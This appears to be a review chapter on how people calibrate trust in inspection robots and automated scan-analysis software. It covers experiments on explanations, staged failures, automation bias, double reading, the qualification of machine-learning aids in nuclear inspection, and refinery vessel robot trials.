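Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, tested whether people understood what had happened during a robot's missions. They analysed responses from 238 lay participants who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot at a gas station. The robot succeeded in two missions, shown as practice, and failed in five. After each video, participants said what they thought had happened and how confident they were, then read the robot's explanation and answered both questions again.

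A control explanation only restated the robot's goal. A second described what the robot could not do, and a third also gave the cause, such as low power. Two others described what the robot had done before it stopped, one with the cause and one without.

Both versions that included the cause helped people identify the fault. The version that described the robot's actions without the cause made people more confident, but their answers were slightly worse, though not significantly. Similarly, if an inspection log records only that a crawler scanned four plates, slowed and then stopped, a reader may feel well informed without knowing why the fifth plate has no readings. Adding that the probe lost contact on pitted steel would give the reader a reason to doubt readings from other pitted plates.

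Trust was highest after the fullest explanation, which gave both the history and the cause. But the robot failed the same five missions whichever explanation people read, so the explanations raised trust without any change in its performance. The higher trust would be an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little before. Robb and colleagues did not compare trust with the robot's performance, so the experiment shows that some explanations made people's mental models more accurate, but not that they made trust better calibrated.

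### Explaining a departure from the plan

An inspection robot may have good reason to change its route, but a person who expected the original route may see the change as a fault. A crawler might go round a bracket, for example, or a drone might avoid a gust near a bridge pier. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied such a change with 82 participants, whose average age was 24. Each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. In training, the robot led them over a bridge. In the actual mission, it left the planned route and headed for a riverbed.

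The robot gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, but it stayed silent for the other half. The outcome also varied. Some participants learned that the riverbed was dry and that they had arrived two minutes early. Others learned that it was not fully dry, that quicksand had made it impassable and that the mission had failed.

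Participants rated the robot's ability, good intentions and integrity on a seven-point scale four times during the mission. Trust fell after the unexplained turn but stayed stable after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the groups, which was still 0.8 points at the end. The explanation did not increase participants' workload ratings.

The outcome had a larger effect at the end, when people whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed. The explanation did not soften the effect of failure. Final trust did not differ significantly between people who had heard a reason that turned out to be wrong and people whose silent robot had succeeded.

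Before the outcome, participants lost trust in the robot that took a detour without explaining it, even though a detour is not in itself a mistake. An explanation prevented this loss equally well whether the stated reason was true or false, so it made trust more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Participants could not check the reason when the robot turned because they could not see the river.

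An inspection robot's explanations are more useful if someone can check them. If a crawler reports that it skipped a weld because a bracket was in the way, the inspector can look for the bracket and arrange another test of the weld. Finding the bracket would give the inspector good reason to trust the crawler's reports of what it covered, but not its crack detection.

### Staged failures and early failures

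In a study of factory work, *How to Achieve Human-Centered Automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) found that a fall in trust could be an improvement, whereas researchers in the experiments on explanations often treated it as something to prevent. Forty-eight people did a manufacturing task with a heavy-load robot in a realistic test environment. Legler and Bullinger varied whether participants received feedback, whether they worked under time pressure and whether the system failed.

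Trust in the control group stayed high throughout, and people disregarded the system's failures, a sign of overtrust. Elsewhere, both feedback and failures reduced trust, while time pressure had no effect. Feedback also reduced safety-critical behaviour, partly because it reduced trust. Trust had been too high to begin with, so the drop probably made it more accurate. People who trusted the robot more also intended more strongly to use it, so a company that measured success by workers' willingness to use a robot could end up favouring the less safe arrangement.

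Legler and Bullinger recommend combining feedback with harmless simulated failures. An inspection team could do something similar, but it would have to tell trainees about the failures. Workers can notice when a factory robot malfunctions, but a scanner that misses a crack gives the same clean result as it does on sound steel. Trainees would need to watch the robot scan plates with known cracks, decide which results to accept, and then learn which cracks it had missed.

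The trainer should also give the true failure rate. Suppose a robot misses 10% of cracks in normal use, but the trainer picks 20 cracks, including 10 that the robot misses, so that trainees can see plenty of failures. Trainees who take the session as typical would conclude that the robot misses half of all cracks, and would trust it too little. They could avoid this error if they knew how the trainer chose the cracks and which features made the missed ones hard to detect.

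People's trust in a robot may depend as much on when they see it fail as on whether they see it fail. In a 2013 experiment, Munjal Desai and colleagues had people drive a remote robot that could also steer itself, and recorded their trust during and after the drive. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but the questionnaires after the drive did not show the loss. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control with it, independently of their trust.

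A simple model suggests why early failures have a large effect that later ratings may not show. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a person's expected trust is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The amount for a failure is usually larger, in line with earlier findings that bad experiences change trust more than good ones.

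Suppose trust is α/(α + β), where α starts at 4 and β at 1, so trust starts at 80%. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. If the robot fails at once, trust falls 23 percentage points to 4/7, or 57%. If it succeeds ten times first, trust rises to 14/15, or 93%, and a failure then lowers it by only 11 points, to 14/17, or 82%. After ten successes and one failure, however, trust is 82% whether the failure comes first or last.

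A large drop in trust after an early failure is partly reasonable, because someone new to a robot has little other evidence about it. The recovery in the model assumes that the person keeps using the robot. Okamura and Yamada point out that people get no new evidence about a machine unless they first change how they use it. An inspector who abandons a crawler after a bad first day may therefore never see the ten successes. Running the crawler on a set of test plates before its first job would give the inspector a longer record, so one miss would have less influence.

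Apologies can restore some trust without such evidence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered building materials and, in a second task, counted the bricks left in a storage area. The counting task resembles inspection because participants had to use a count that the robot made out of their sight. Success increased trust and failure sharply reduced it. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

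Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's interaction and communication. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which makes sense because an apology is not evidence that the next count will be right. As in Perkins and colleagues' game, a higher rating after an apology does not mean that trust was better calibrated.

Accurate feedback about failures gives people a better reason to trust a robot. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, correct spoken feedback increased trust when the robot was failing but made no significant difference when it worked reliably. Most participants said afterwards that the feedback had served as a warning. Because the feedback was correct, they had reason to trust the warnings even when the robot's work was unreliable.

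### Trust in a second device

People sometimes judge a robot by what they have seen another one do. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people a computer-generated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a different device that they had not yet seen at work. Half rated another self-driving vehicle, and half rated a drone that carried luggage through a city.

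Trust in the second device rose after the video, about as much for the drone as for the vehicle, although the researchers had expected a greater effect for the more similar device. One participant wrote that the drone would probably work well because the parking had been smooth. How well a car parks is very weak evidence of how well a drone flies, so these participants' trust increased without obviously becoming more accurate.

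Part of the rise could have come from answering the same questions twice, because there was no comparison group that watched no video. The researchers did not check whether all participants realised that the two devices were separate. They tested only successes, so the results don't show whether a failure by one robot would lower trust in another.

The researchers also tried putting an animated character on each device. General trust rose less when the two devices had different characters than when one character moved from the first device to the second, but neither arrangement differed significantly from having no character. A hull inspection team could cautiously apply this by giving the drone and the crawler different names and separate result screens, so that a smooth flight does not raise trust in the thickness readings. Showing each robot's test record beside its results would be even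 more useful.

### Reading trust from eye movements

A system that warns people about overtrust has to detect it first. Okamura and Yamada's rule works only when people make visible choices, and an inspector who silently accepts a screen of results makes few. Wang and colleagues tried to detect miscalibrated trust from eye movements. Ten people supervised a simulated surveillance system and accepted or rejected each of its alarms about suspicious targets. The system was 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants knew the level before each session of 30 tasks. They filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks, and the researchers used the α and β model to estimate trust between questionnaires.

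An eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Wang and colleagues trained a machine learning model to classify a person's state as undertrust, calibrated trust or overtrust. They associate more time on saccades with scanning the screen to check the system, and long fixations with relying on it.

The model identified 88% of the undertrust segments but only 51% of the overtrust ones, and it classified almost all the other overtrust segments as calibrated. A warning system built on this model would give no warning for about half of the overtrust. For inspection, missing overtrust is the worse error, since it can let a cracked part stay in use.

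The labels are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues put trust scores and reliability on scales from 0 to 100 and called trust calibrated if the two were within 5% of each other. When the system was 80% reliable, a trust score between 76 and 84 counted as calibrated. But someone who correctly believes that the system is right 80% of the time may score only 70 on a trust questionnaire because they consider that a mediocre record for a safety task.

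Ten participants are also too few to show that the model would work on new people, and Jimenez Gil and colleagues' gaze models did much worse on people outside the training data. A long fixation can have other explanations during an inspection, such as an expert carefully examining a faint crack.

### From simulated potholes to real structures

Okamura and Yamada's warnings were well timed partly because they had set the drone's reliability themselves. On a real structure, the system would have to estimate the robot's reliability from the conditions, for example by measuring the thickness of the paint under a crawler. It would also need an estimate of the inspector's performance, which Okamura and Yamada suggest getting from trial runs. That would be feasible, but few owners have such figures. If a warning system assumed that inspectors performed at the simulator's 75%, but they were as poor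 at finding weld cracks as those in the 2001 bridge trials, it could prompt people to switch from a mediocre robot to a worse manual inspection.

Flaws are also much rarer on most structures than the potholes in these experiments, which were at a third of the checkpoints. This affects the rule because the rule compares only the share of correct results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 welds are cracked. Software that never reports a crack is correct on 990 welds, or 99%. An inspector who finds 9 of the cracks but wrongly flags 5% of the sound welds is correct on roughly 950, or 95%. Under the rule, an inspector who works by hand is therefore undertrusting the software, even though it finds no cracks.

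The comparison changes once costs are included. If a missed crack costs as much as 500 false calls, the software's errors cost as much as 5,000 false calls and the inspector's about 550. Okamura's dissertation discusses extending the method with expected utility functions, which could account for such costs. This extension would be essential for inspection. The system should also compare probabilities of detection and false call rates separately.

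Rare flaws also make it harder for people to learn from experience. In the simulator, the drone's reliability dropped abruptly from 90% to 50% amid thunder and darkness, whereas a crawler's performance might decline gradually as its probe wears, with no visible sign. If the crawler passes 50 sound welds a day and misses one crack a month, an inspector has almost no chance of noticing from the results alone. The difference between Okamura and Yamada's control group and the group that saw the words may therefore understate the need for a warning, but knowing when to issue one would also be much harder in a real system.

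Most participants were lay people who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Experts may behave differently in ways that are hard to predict. The underwater vehicle specialists preferred short reasons, whereas lay people watching the failing robot did best when told the cause. The lay people's trust was highest with the longest explanation, which Robb and colleagues suggest expert operators might find too wordy. An experienced inspector may also ignore a warning that contradicts their judgement, and sometimes be right to do so.

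The sessions were also short. Okamura and Yamada's storm results cover six checkpoints per person. A warning that stands out for a few minutes may become routine over a season of inspections, especially if many warnings are false. Suppose a crawler measures paint thickness to decide when to warn, and 20 of 1,000 welds have paint thick enough to hide cracks. If it correctly warns on 18 of these but also warns on 5% of the other 980, 49 of its 67 warnings will be unnecessary. An inspector who learned to dismiss the warnings would miss the 18 useful ones too.

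A more realistic trial could run for several weeks on a retired vessel or pipeline section with flaws the researchers had already mapped. Qualified inspectors would decide which of the robot's results to accept, some with warnings and explanations and some without. The researchers could compare each inspector's estimate of the robot's detection rate with the actual rate for each type of surface, and count the cracks that the robot missed but the inspectors caught on recheck.

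## Nuclear plants: automated help in reading weld and tube scans

The nuclear industry has for decades tested inspectors on flaws whose positions only the examiners know, which few owners of bridges or ships do. It also separates the machine's work from the person's more clearly than most industries. A mechanised scanner collects the data, often where radiation limits how long people can stay, and an analyst reads it later on a screen. The analyst has to trust the data and any software that marks up the data, but rarely has to trust the way the scanner moves.

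### How scans are made and read

To inspect a pipe weld, a motorised scanner moves an ultrasonic probe along the joint in small steps and records each echo with its position. Software turns the echoes into images, such as a slice through the metal or a plan view in which colour shows the strength of the echo.

Steam generators need a different method. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and heats a separate supply of water outside them, so a cracked tube can let radioactive water escape. A machine pushes a coil through each tube. Alternating current in the coil creates small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack disturbs these currents and changes the coil's signal, but dents, deposits and the plates that hold the tubes in place also change it.

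In both weld and tube scans, the analyst looks for indications, which are signals that may come from a flaw, then works out what caused each one and measures it. Software already helps people read tube data, according to *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, a summary of work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. How useful the software is depends on how sensitive engineers make it. Researchers at Argonne, another US national laboratory, repeatedly adjusted such software on data from a mock-up of a steam generator. They tried different settings for different regions and measured the effect on probability of detection and false calls.

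For ultrasonic scans, software can highlight a whole region or draw a box around the indication. EPRI prefers the box, but it requires a more complex model and more training examples with more detailed human labels. In field trials, EPRI's own software marked about 3% of the data on average, according to EPRI Journal (2025), even though its developers had set it to favour detection. An analyst who reads only the marked data accepts the other 97% as sound because the software found nothing there.

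### An experiment with an unreliable aid

Marija Bertovic, a psychologist who worked at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, studied how people use automated help in reading scans. Her research in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016) began with a risk analysis of the mechanised tests planned for the copper canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. The participating specialists considered the eddy-current method less vulnerable to human failure than the others because they trusted the software that helps read its data. Bertovic wanted to know what would happen if people trusted the software and it failed.

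Seventy trainees in materials testing took part, none of whom had evaluated scan data before. Each received seven images of a canister weld, with 36 indications from real defects, and reports that an automated aid had supposedly produced. Bertovic had written the reports and planted seven errors in them: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. The reports were wrong on about 18% of the items. She told half the trainees that the aid's results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were "not always correct". Both groups had to check the reports using a short written procedure.

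Bertovic excluded two trainees who had apparently misunderstood the task. The other 68 each accepted at least one of the seven planted errors. On average they accepted a little over half: 1.75 of the three omissions, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false alarms.

The trainees also rejected correct advice. The aid found and measured 31 indications correctly, but 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size, and 15% rejected at least one correct detection. On average, a trainee changed about 11% of the correct sizes and rejected about 1% of the correct detections. The table compares the aid's reports with the average result after a trainee checked them.

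| Errors | In the aid's reports | After a trainee's check |
|---|---|---|
| Indications missed, of 36 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.8 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.5 |

The trainees' checks improved detection but made sizing worse. Given such a result, an owner could have people search for indications the software missed and leave sizing to the software unless someone has a specific reason to doubt a measurement.

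Bertovic told trainees different things about the aid, but this made no significant difference to how they later rated its performance. They had all been shown the same errors, and nearly 80% noticed one within the first third of the task. These trainees accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 among those who first noticed one later. Seeing an early failure may have made people more careful, but careful people would also notice errors sooner, so the comparison cannot establish which caused the other.

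Recordings of 44 trainees' screens showed that only 39% measured all 36 indications, although the procedure required it. Those who accepted two or more of the aid's omissions had zoomed in on fewer indications. Trainees less inclined to take risks accepted an average of 2.4 of the four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for those more inclined to. Cautious trainees may have felt that agreeing with the aid was the safe choice.

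Many trainees relied on the aid too much and too little in the same session. Of the 68 trainees, 41 accepted at least two of its errors and also changed at least one correct result to a wrong one. The two tendencies were almost unrelated, so a question about overall trust could not have revealed both.

People may change a correct size without mistrusting the aid, however. Bertovic thinks some trainees misunderstood the sizing rule or made mistakes in the spreadsheet. Another of her experiments supports this. Trainees and researchers who read ultrasonic images without an aid wrongly sized five or six indications, about as many as the people who checked the aid's reports. The people checking reports may have remeasured the indications as instructed and made beginners' mistakes.

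The unaided group missed only about one of 37 indications and reported no false alarms, so the aid's errors may have misled people during detection. The comparison is rough because the images and methods differed. Bertovic's aid experiment had no control group that read the same images without the aid, so it could not measure how much the aid changed people's errors.

### Automation bias and complacency

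Bertovic attributes much of the wrongly accepted advice to automation bias, a term that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in 1996. This bias leads people to make errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine did not report, such as an unmarked crack, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, for example by confirming a false alarm.

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers recognise it when people detect fewer malfunctions with a machine in control than when they do the task by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

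Studies with control groups provide stronger evidence than Bertovic's experiment. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people who were not pilots detected 59% of the events with an aid and 97% without it. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues later asked experienced film readers to examine 60 mammograms, half of which showed breast cancer. A computer aid marked 10 cancers correctly, marked the wrong spot on 11 images and left nine cancers unmarked. Readers with the aid found fewer of those last 20 cancers than readers without it. Reading mammograms is similar to reading weld images, but radiologists normally see cancer in far fewer than half of the mammograms they read.

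A better aid reduces these errors but also gives people less reason to check. Oakley, Mouloua and Hancock found in 2003 that people detected a smaller share of a system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. Suppose one aid misses 100 of 1,000 flaws and analysts catch half of those, leaving 50. A better aid misses only 20, but analysts catch only a fifth of those, leaving 16. The better aid is safer overall, but analysts now recover only four flaws instead of 50. A plant that still counted on analysts to catch half of the misses would trust the combination too much.

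A person who samples a reliable aid's results at a sensible rate may be well calibrated rather than complacent, as with the bare welds earlier. The trainees, however, skipped steps in the procedure while using an aid that made an error on almost one item in five.

According to research that Bertovic reviews, telling people that an aid can fail does little to prevent automation bias, whereas experiencing failures in training makes them check more. Legler and Bullinger's staged failures with a factory robot had a similar effect. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either, since studies also found it in professional pilots. Bertovic therefore recommends that training for inspection personnel include failures of the aid and explain why they happen.

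Automation may also weaken the skills people need to check it. In an interview with BAM, the institute where she did this research, Bertovic lists skill loss and overreliance among the new risks of automation. Analysts who mostly see data that software has marked get little practice at finding faint signals in unmarked data.

### Why a second reader may add less than expected

In the United States, two analysts or teams normally read steam-generator tube data separately, and a more senior analyst resolves the differences between their reports. Arrangements for other inspections are less consistent. German nuclear standards require the plant owner and the authorised inspector to independently carry out manual ultrasonic tests of the reactor's main cooling circuit, but Bertovic found no equivalent requirement for reading data from mechanised tests, and no official requirement for double inspection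 in Sweden. In other industries, a supervisor often checked only the report sheet. These descriptions date from 2014 and 2015.

People sometimes make less effort on a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 2013 study by Manzey and colleagues, people who believed that a partner was also monitoring an automated system checked it less and were more likely to miss a failure. The effect was smaller when they expected feedback on their individual performance. Another study found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by an automated aid.

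Bertovic looked for social loafing among people reading scans and did not find it. In one experiment, 29 trainees and researchers read 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. They did equally well both times. In another, 55 people checked a report with 13 errors, supposedly written by a colleague. Some were told the colleague had long experience, but this did not make them check less carefully. On average, participants found more indications than the colleague had and removed most of the false alarms.

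These results do not show that experienced colleagues check each other equally well. The invented colleague got about a third of the items wrong, and the participants could see that. An analyst who has worked for years with a partner who is nearly always right has much more reason to check that partner's work less carefully. The participants also knew that their task concerned nuclear waste and found the work useful for their careers, which probably made them try harder.

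A simple calculation suggests that lower effort is not the greatest danger. If two analysts each find 90% of flawed tubes and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If each relaxes because of the other and finds only 80%, they miss 4%, which is still better than the 10% that one careful analyst would miss. With equal detection rates, the pair would do worse than that analyst only if each found less than about 68%.

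A second analyst catches fewer of the first one's misses when their errors have a common cause. Suppose software marks 92% of the flawed tubes, both analysts read only the marked tubes, and each finds 98% of the flaws there. Each analyst finds about 90% of all the flaws, but together they miss about 8%, because neither looks at the unmarked tubes.

Resolving differences cannot correct this, because the analysts agree that the unmarked tubes are sound. Their agreement could also mislead plant staff who estimate how many flaws both analysts missed. If 100 tubes were flawed and each analyst independently found 90, 81 would appear on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100, so staff would know that the analysts had together found 99 of 100. With the shared software, each analyst would still find 90, but 88 would appear on both lists. The estimate would fall to about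 92, the same number the analysts had found together. Staff would conclude that no flawed tubes had been missed, when eight remained.

Having one analyst read all the data without the software would restore much of the independence. A second program might also help, but only if its developers had trained or tuned it on different data. A colleague who signs the report after glancing at its findings is not an independent check. Bertovic recommends that the second inspector not know who made the first inspection or what it found. She also recommends making each person's work identifiable and giving them feedback.

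### Blind tests on test pieces

The industry's main evidence about inspectors comes from performance demonstration. Inspectors examine flawed samples without knowing where the flaws are, and examiners compare the inspectors' reports with the true positions and sizes. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published requirements for these tests in 1989 as Appendix VIII of its pressure vessel code, covering inspectors, procedures and equipment. Utilities funded a shared programme at EPRI in 1991 and had until 1997 to comply fully, according to EPRI Journal (2026).

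Before that, the rules mainly prescribed how to carry out the examination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed qualification requirements, and a group of industry experts then developed the idea of testing the whole ultrasonic system. The NRC describes this as a revolutionary change. It also gave owners much better grounds for trust, since an inspector can follow a prescribed method exactly and still miss cracks.

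A pass does not prove a high probability of detection, however. An inspector who finds ten out of ten flaws could still have a true probability of detection as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding 29 out of 29 would support a figure of at least 90%. The samples also have to contain the kinds of flaw that occur in the plant.

People may behave differently during a test. Bertovic describes a study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally inspect much faster, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. They worked as usual once the researchers assured them of anonymity. A blind test can therefore overstate how well the same inspector performs on an ordinary shift.

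### Qualifying software that learns

Software performs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which develops guidance for nuclear inspections, considers this an advantage of machine learning. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) sets out how to test such software, distinguishes four ways of using it, and concludes that all four need qualification.

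| Use of the software | What the analyst reads | Reason for qualifying the software |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading after a person's own analysis | All the data | Knowing its results may influence the analyst |
| Alerts during a person's analysis | All the data, with marks | The marks influence the analyst |
| Filter | Mainly the marked areas | It alone clears the unmarked areas |
| Full analysis | None | It finds, identifies and measures the flaws |

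The supplier must first freeze the software so that it stops learning and the version in the plant is the one that passed qualification. ENIQ suggests that a copy could keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors could not use its results until it had qualified as a new version.

As in other ENIQ qualifications, the evidence consists of a technical justification, which explains why the system should work, and practical trials, which test whether it does. For a conventional method, engineers can often use physics to argue that if it finds the hardest flaws, it will find the others. It is harder to explain why a neural network accepted or rejected a signal, so ENIQ expects the justification to rely more on experiments. The supplier must describe the training data, show that it covers the relevant flaws and harmless signals, and keep the final test data separate from it.

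ENIQ recommends one blind trial instead of the usual open and blind trials. Developers must not know the trial data beforehand, and the data should include flaws smaller than those the software has to find, to show its margin. Flaw types that were scarce in the training data may count as worst cases, even if a person can see them easily.

ENIQ advises watching the false call rate after qualification for early signs of trouble. Suppose software examines 1,000 sound sections and five flawed ones. If unfamiliar data raises its false call rate from 2% to 4%, the analyst will see about 40 false calls instead of 20. If its detection rate falls from 95% to 80%, it will miss an average of one flaw instead of 0.25, and nobody will notice the change.

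This warning works only if scans of sound metal also look unfamiliar, as they might well with a new probe or a different weld material. If only the flaws are new, for example because a different type of corrosion has started, sound metal will look the same as before and the false call rate may not change. Plants would then need test pieces with the new type of flaw, or a person to read some of the unmarked data.

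ENIQ sees no change for inspectors who use qualified machine-learning software, since to them it is another version-controlled program. That underestimates how much the inspector affects the result. Human analysts still take a separate blind qualification, but if they take it without the software, neither their test nor the software's measures how the two perform together. Bertovic's trainees made more sizing errors than the aid they were checking. Experienced analysts would probably do better, but a plant can find out only by testing them with the software they will use.

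### Detection and false calls in US tests

Bertovic cites laboratory studies from 2000 to 2010 in which software detected 94% of simple artificial flaws in ultrasonic data and 99% in eddy-current data. Real flaws have more complicated shapes, and the NRC has since paid national laboratories to test commercial machine-learning systems on more realistic material.

PNNL received two versions of a vendor's model, in April and July 2025, and ran them on ultrasonic scans of dissimilar metal welds, which join different metals such as carbon steel and stainless steel. An inspector with the highest level of certification compared each of the models' marks with the true condition of the weld. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that the first model missed some flaws, and that the second found them all but made more false calls. Elen gives no percentages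 and names the high false call rate as a limitation. Without the numbers of flaws and sound sections, the 100% detection rate in this test is weak evidence of the rate to expect in a plant.

False call figures also depend on how researchers count. In an example that PNNL presented in June 2025, the software made six marks where there were two flaws. The researchers accepted one mark for each flaw and rejected the other four. Three of these were on a flaw already marked, and one had no size. An analyst would probably recognise the three as echoes from the same crack, but would still have to spend time on them. Two vendors' false call rates are comparable only if the same people have graded both.

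*Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024) gives clearer evidence of how a neural network performs on unfamiliar flaws. The network's accuracy depended on the type, size and location of the flaw, and was low for small flaws and for those inside the weld. It had been trained on cracks produced by repeated heating and cooling. After retraining with images of saw cuts, it did well on other saw cuts. Extra examples can therefore fill a known gap in the training data, but a saw cut is a simple, clean slot, so success on saw cuts is weak evidence that the network would recognize a new kind of crack.

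An analyst would therefore be right to doubt such software when it reports no small flaws inside a weld, even if its average accuracy were high. Elen lists further tests of artificially modified flaw data and of whether models need retraining for each site. If they do, evidence from one plant will justify less trust at another.

### What regulators accept in 2026

US plants must follow the ASME code's inspection rules because federal regulations incorporate the code. According to an NRC presentation, qualified inspectors still analyse most of the data manually, and the reasons for interest in machine learning are cost, time and an expected shortage of inspectors. Automated analysis already helps people read steam-generator data, and the debate is now about ultrasonic scans.

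EPRI and PNNL describe the state of that technology differently. EPRI held field trials in 2022 and 2023 on the penetrations in reactor vessel heads, the openings through which control rods and instruments pass, and says its AI-assisted technique is available for use. According to PNNL's summary, machine-learning systems are close to being able to pass performance demonstration tests for the same components. Both can be right if the plant uses the software to help a qualified analyst, not to replace one. But an analyst who reads only the areas the software marks depends on it to clear the rest, so by ENIQ's reasoning the software would still need its own test. EPRI also developed the technique and has an interest in its use.

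At the start of 2026, the industry was still working on a common test for such software. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) for 21 and 22 January lists a presentation on developing a qualification protocol for AI, and talks on human factors and the NRC's own perspective. The NRC began reviewing how its existing rules apply to AI in nuclear uses in June 2023. The established basis for trust is still performance demonstration under the code, with a qualified person responsible for the result.

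New rules could come through code cases, which are alternatives to parts of the ASME code. The NRC reviews them and lists those that plants may use voluntarily, and NRC (2026) proposed an update to these lists in February. A plant can also ask the NRC to approve an alternative for its own inspections. Later decisions may refer to "super intelligence", or "SI", which the agency has begun to write instead of "artificial intelligence" following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, both terms refer to the same technologies, so a document about "SI" in inspection may concern an ordinary crack-detection program.

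In Europe, ENIQ provides a common method that countries can adapt to their own requirements, and national authorities decide what plants may do. The fifth issue of its general methodology, ENIQ (2026), added the machine-learning guidance to its table of recommended practices in May. *Machine Learning for NDT in the Finnish Nuclear Industry* reports that, in earlier discussions with Finnish researchers, organisations that qualify inspections considered the ENIQ framework flexible enough to cover a system with a machine-learning component. They accepted a way to test the software, but each system still has to pass.

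## Refinery vessels: trials that set robots against human entry

Refineries and chemical plants keep oil, gas and chemicals in pressure vessels, well above atmospheric pressure, and keep liquids in storage tanks at or near atmospheric pressure. Both kinds of container corrode from the inside, where the damage is hidden while the plant is running. A person can usually enter a refinery vessel once it is empty and clean, whereas radiation often keeps inspectors away from the metal in nuclear plants. Refinery owners can therefore compare a robot's results with an inspector's.

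### Why companies want people out of vessels

Before anyone enters a vessel, the operator has to shut it down and disconnect it from the live plant, because closing a valve is not enough. Crews then remove everything that could give off flammable or toxic gas and put up scaffolding in larger vessels. The inspection often takes only a few hours, after which crews reverse all these steps, according to a European Commission announcement carried by EuropaWire (2013).

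*Something to Prove* (Brown, 2018), an article in the magazine of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives safety as one reason for using robots. Twain Pigott, Dow Chemical's lead robot specialist, told Brown that confined spaces, falls and equipment cleaning accounted for the largest number of injuries and deaths in the industry. Another reason is cost. According to Maslin's *Testing high-tech solutions for asset integrity*, Paul Jackson of the engineering company ABB said in 2017 that the work that makes an inspection possible accounts for 95–97% of its cost.

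An internal inspection has to establish how thick the wall is, how fast it is thinning, whether it has pits or cracks, and whether the fittings inside are sound. The surface also has to be clean enough for damage to show. One contractor told Maslin that a wall can look flawless until grit blasting reveals a surface like the bubbly inside of an Aero chocolate bar.

Owners can avoid human entry through remote internal inspection, which sends a robot or camera into the empty vessel, or non-intrusive inspection, which scans the wall from outside, often while the vessel is running. ESR Technology's *Remote internal inspection of pressure vessels* points out that a scan from outside gives no information about the internal fittings. ESR is an engineering firm that writes guidance for HOIS, a joint industry programme on inspection.

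### What PETROBOT built and who judged it

PETROBOT was a three-year EU project that began in September 2013. Shell led a group of ten companies, including plant operators, robot makers and the inspection company Dekra, and the EU paid €3.7 million of the €6.2 million budget. The partners wanted robots to inspect out-of-service pressure vessels and the floors of storage tanks that still held product. The robots' instruments had to provide the same "inspection capacity" as an inspector. CORDIS gives an estimated saving for industry of €350 million a year.

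The project produced four robots, which were to look for weld cracks, pits and thinning.

| Robot | How it reaches the surface | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | Large crawler with magnetic wheels | Less agile than BIKE |
| BIKE | Small magnetic crawler that climbs over obstacles | Carries less equipment than FAST |
| SNAKE | Jointed arm that enters through a small opening and need not touch the walls | Short reach, small load |
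| TANK | Crawler that works under the stored liquid | Inspects only the floor |

As on bridges, a fair comparison of robots and inspectors would need a better reference than the inspector's own report. PETROBOT's public accounts describe the robots and the damage they were meant to find. They do not report how many defects the robots and inspectors each found or missed, so no published figures support the claim that the robots matched people.

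The European Commission appointed a team that reviewed the project four times. One member, Erik Zeelenberg, was an inspection specialist at LRQA, an inspection body that was not among the ten partners. He called PETROBOT an important first step but considered the scope for using robots "rather limited" because the equipment that needs inspection is so diverse. He suggested designing new vessels with robots in mind and limiting each inspection to the areas at greatest risk. The table shows the limits of the robots' reach. Magnetic wheels also don't grip the common grades of stainless steel, and a crawler on carbon steel may be unable to pass closely spaced trays.

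Later trials have left the same gap. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company tried BIKE at gas-processing sites, and JPT's *Robotic Vessel Inspections Keep People Out of Harm's Way* calls the trial successful but does not compare the robot's findings with an inspector's. SPRINT Robotics, an industry group that grew out of PETROBOT, did compare robots with human entry at a Total test site in Dunkirk, but it offers the report only to member companies (SPRINT Robotics, 2026). TWI's *Robotic Inspection Increasing Benefits To The Energy Industry* (2024) lists the report as an internal publication. Members may have good evidence for trusting the robots, but workers and regulators outside the group cannot check it.

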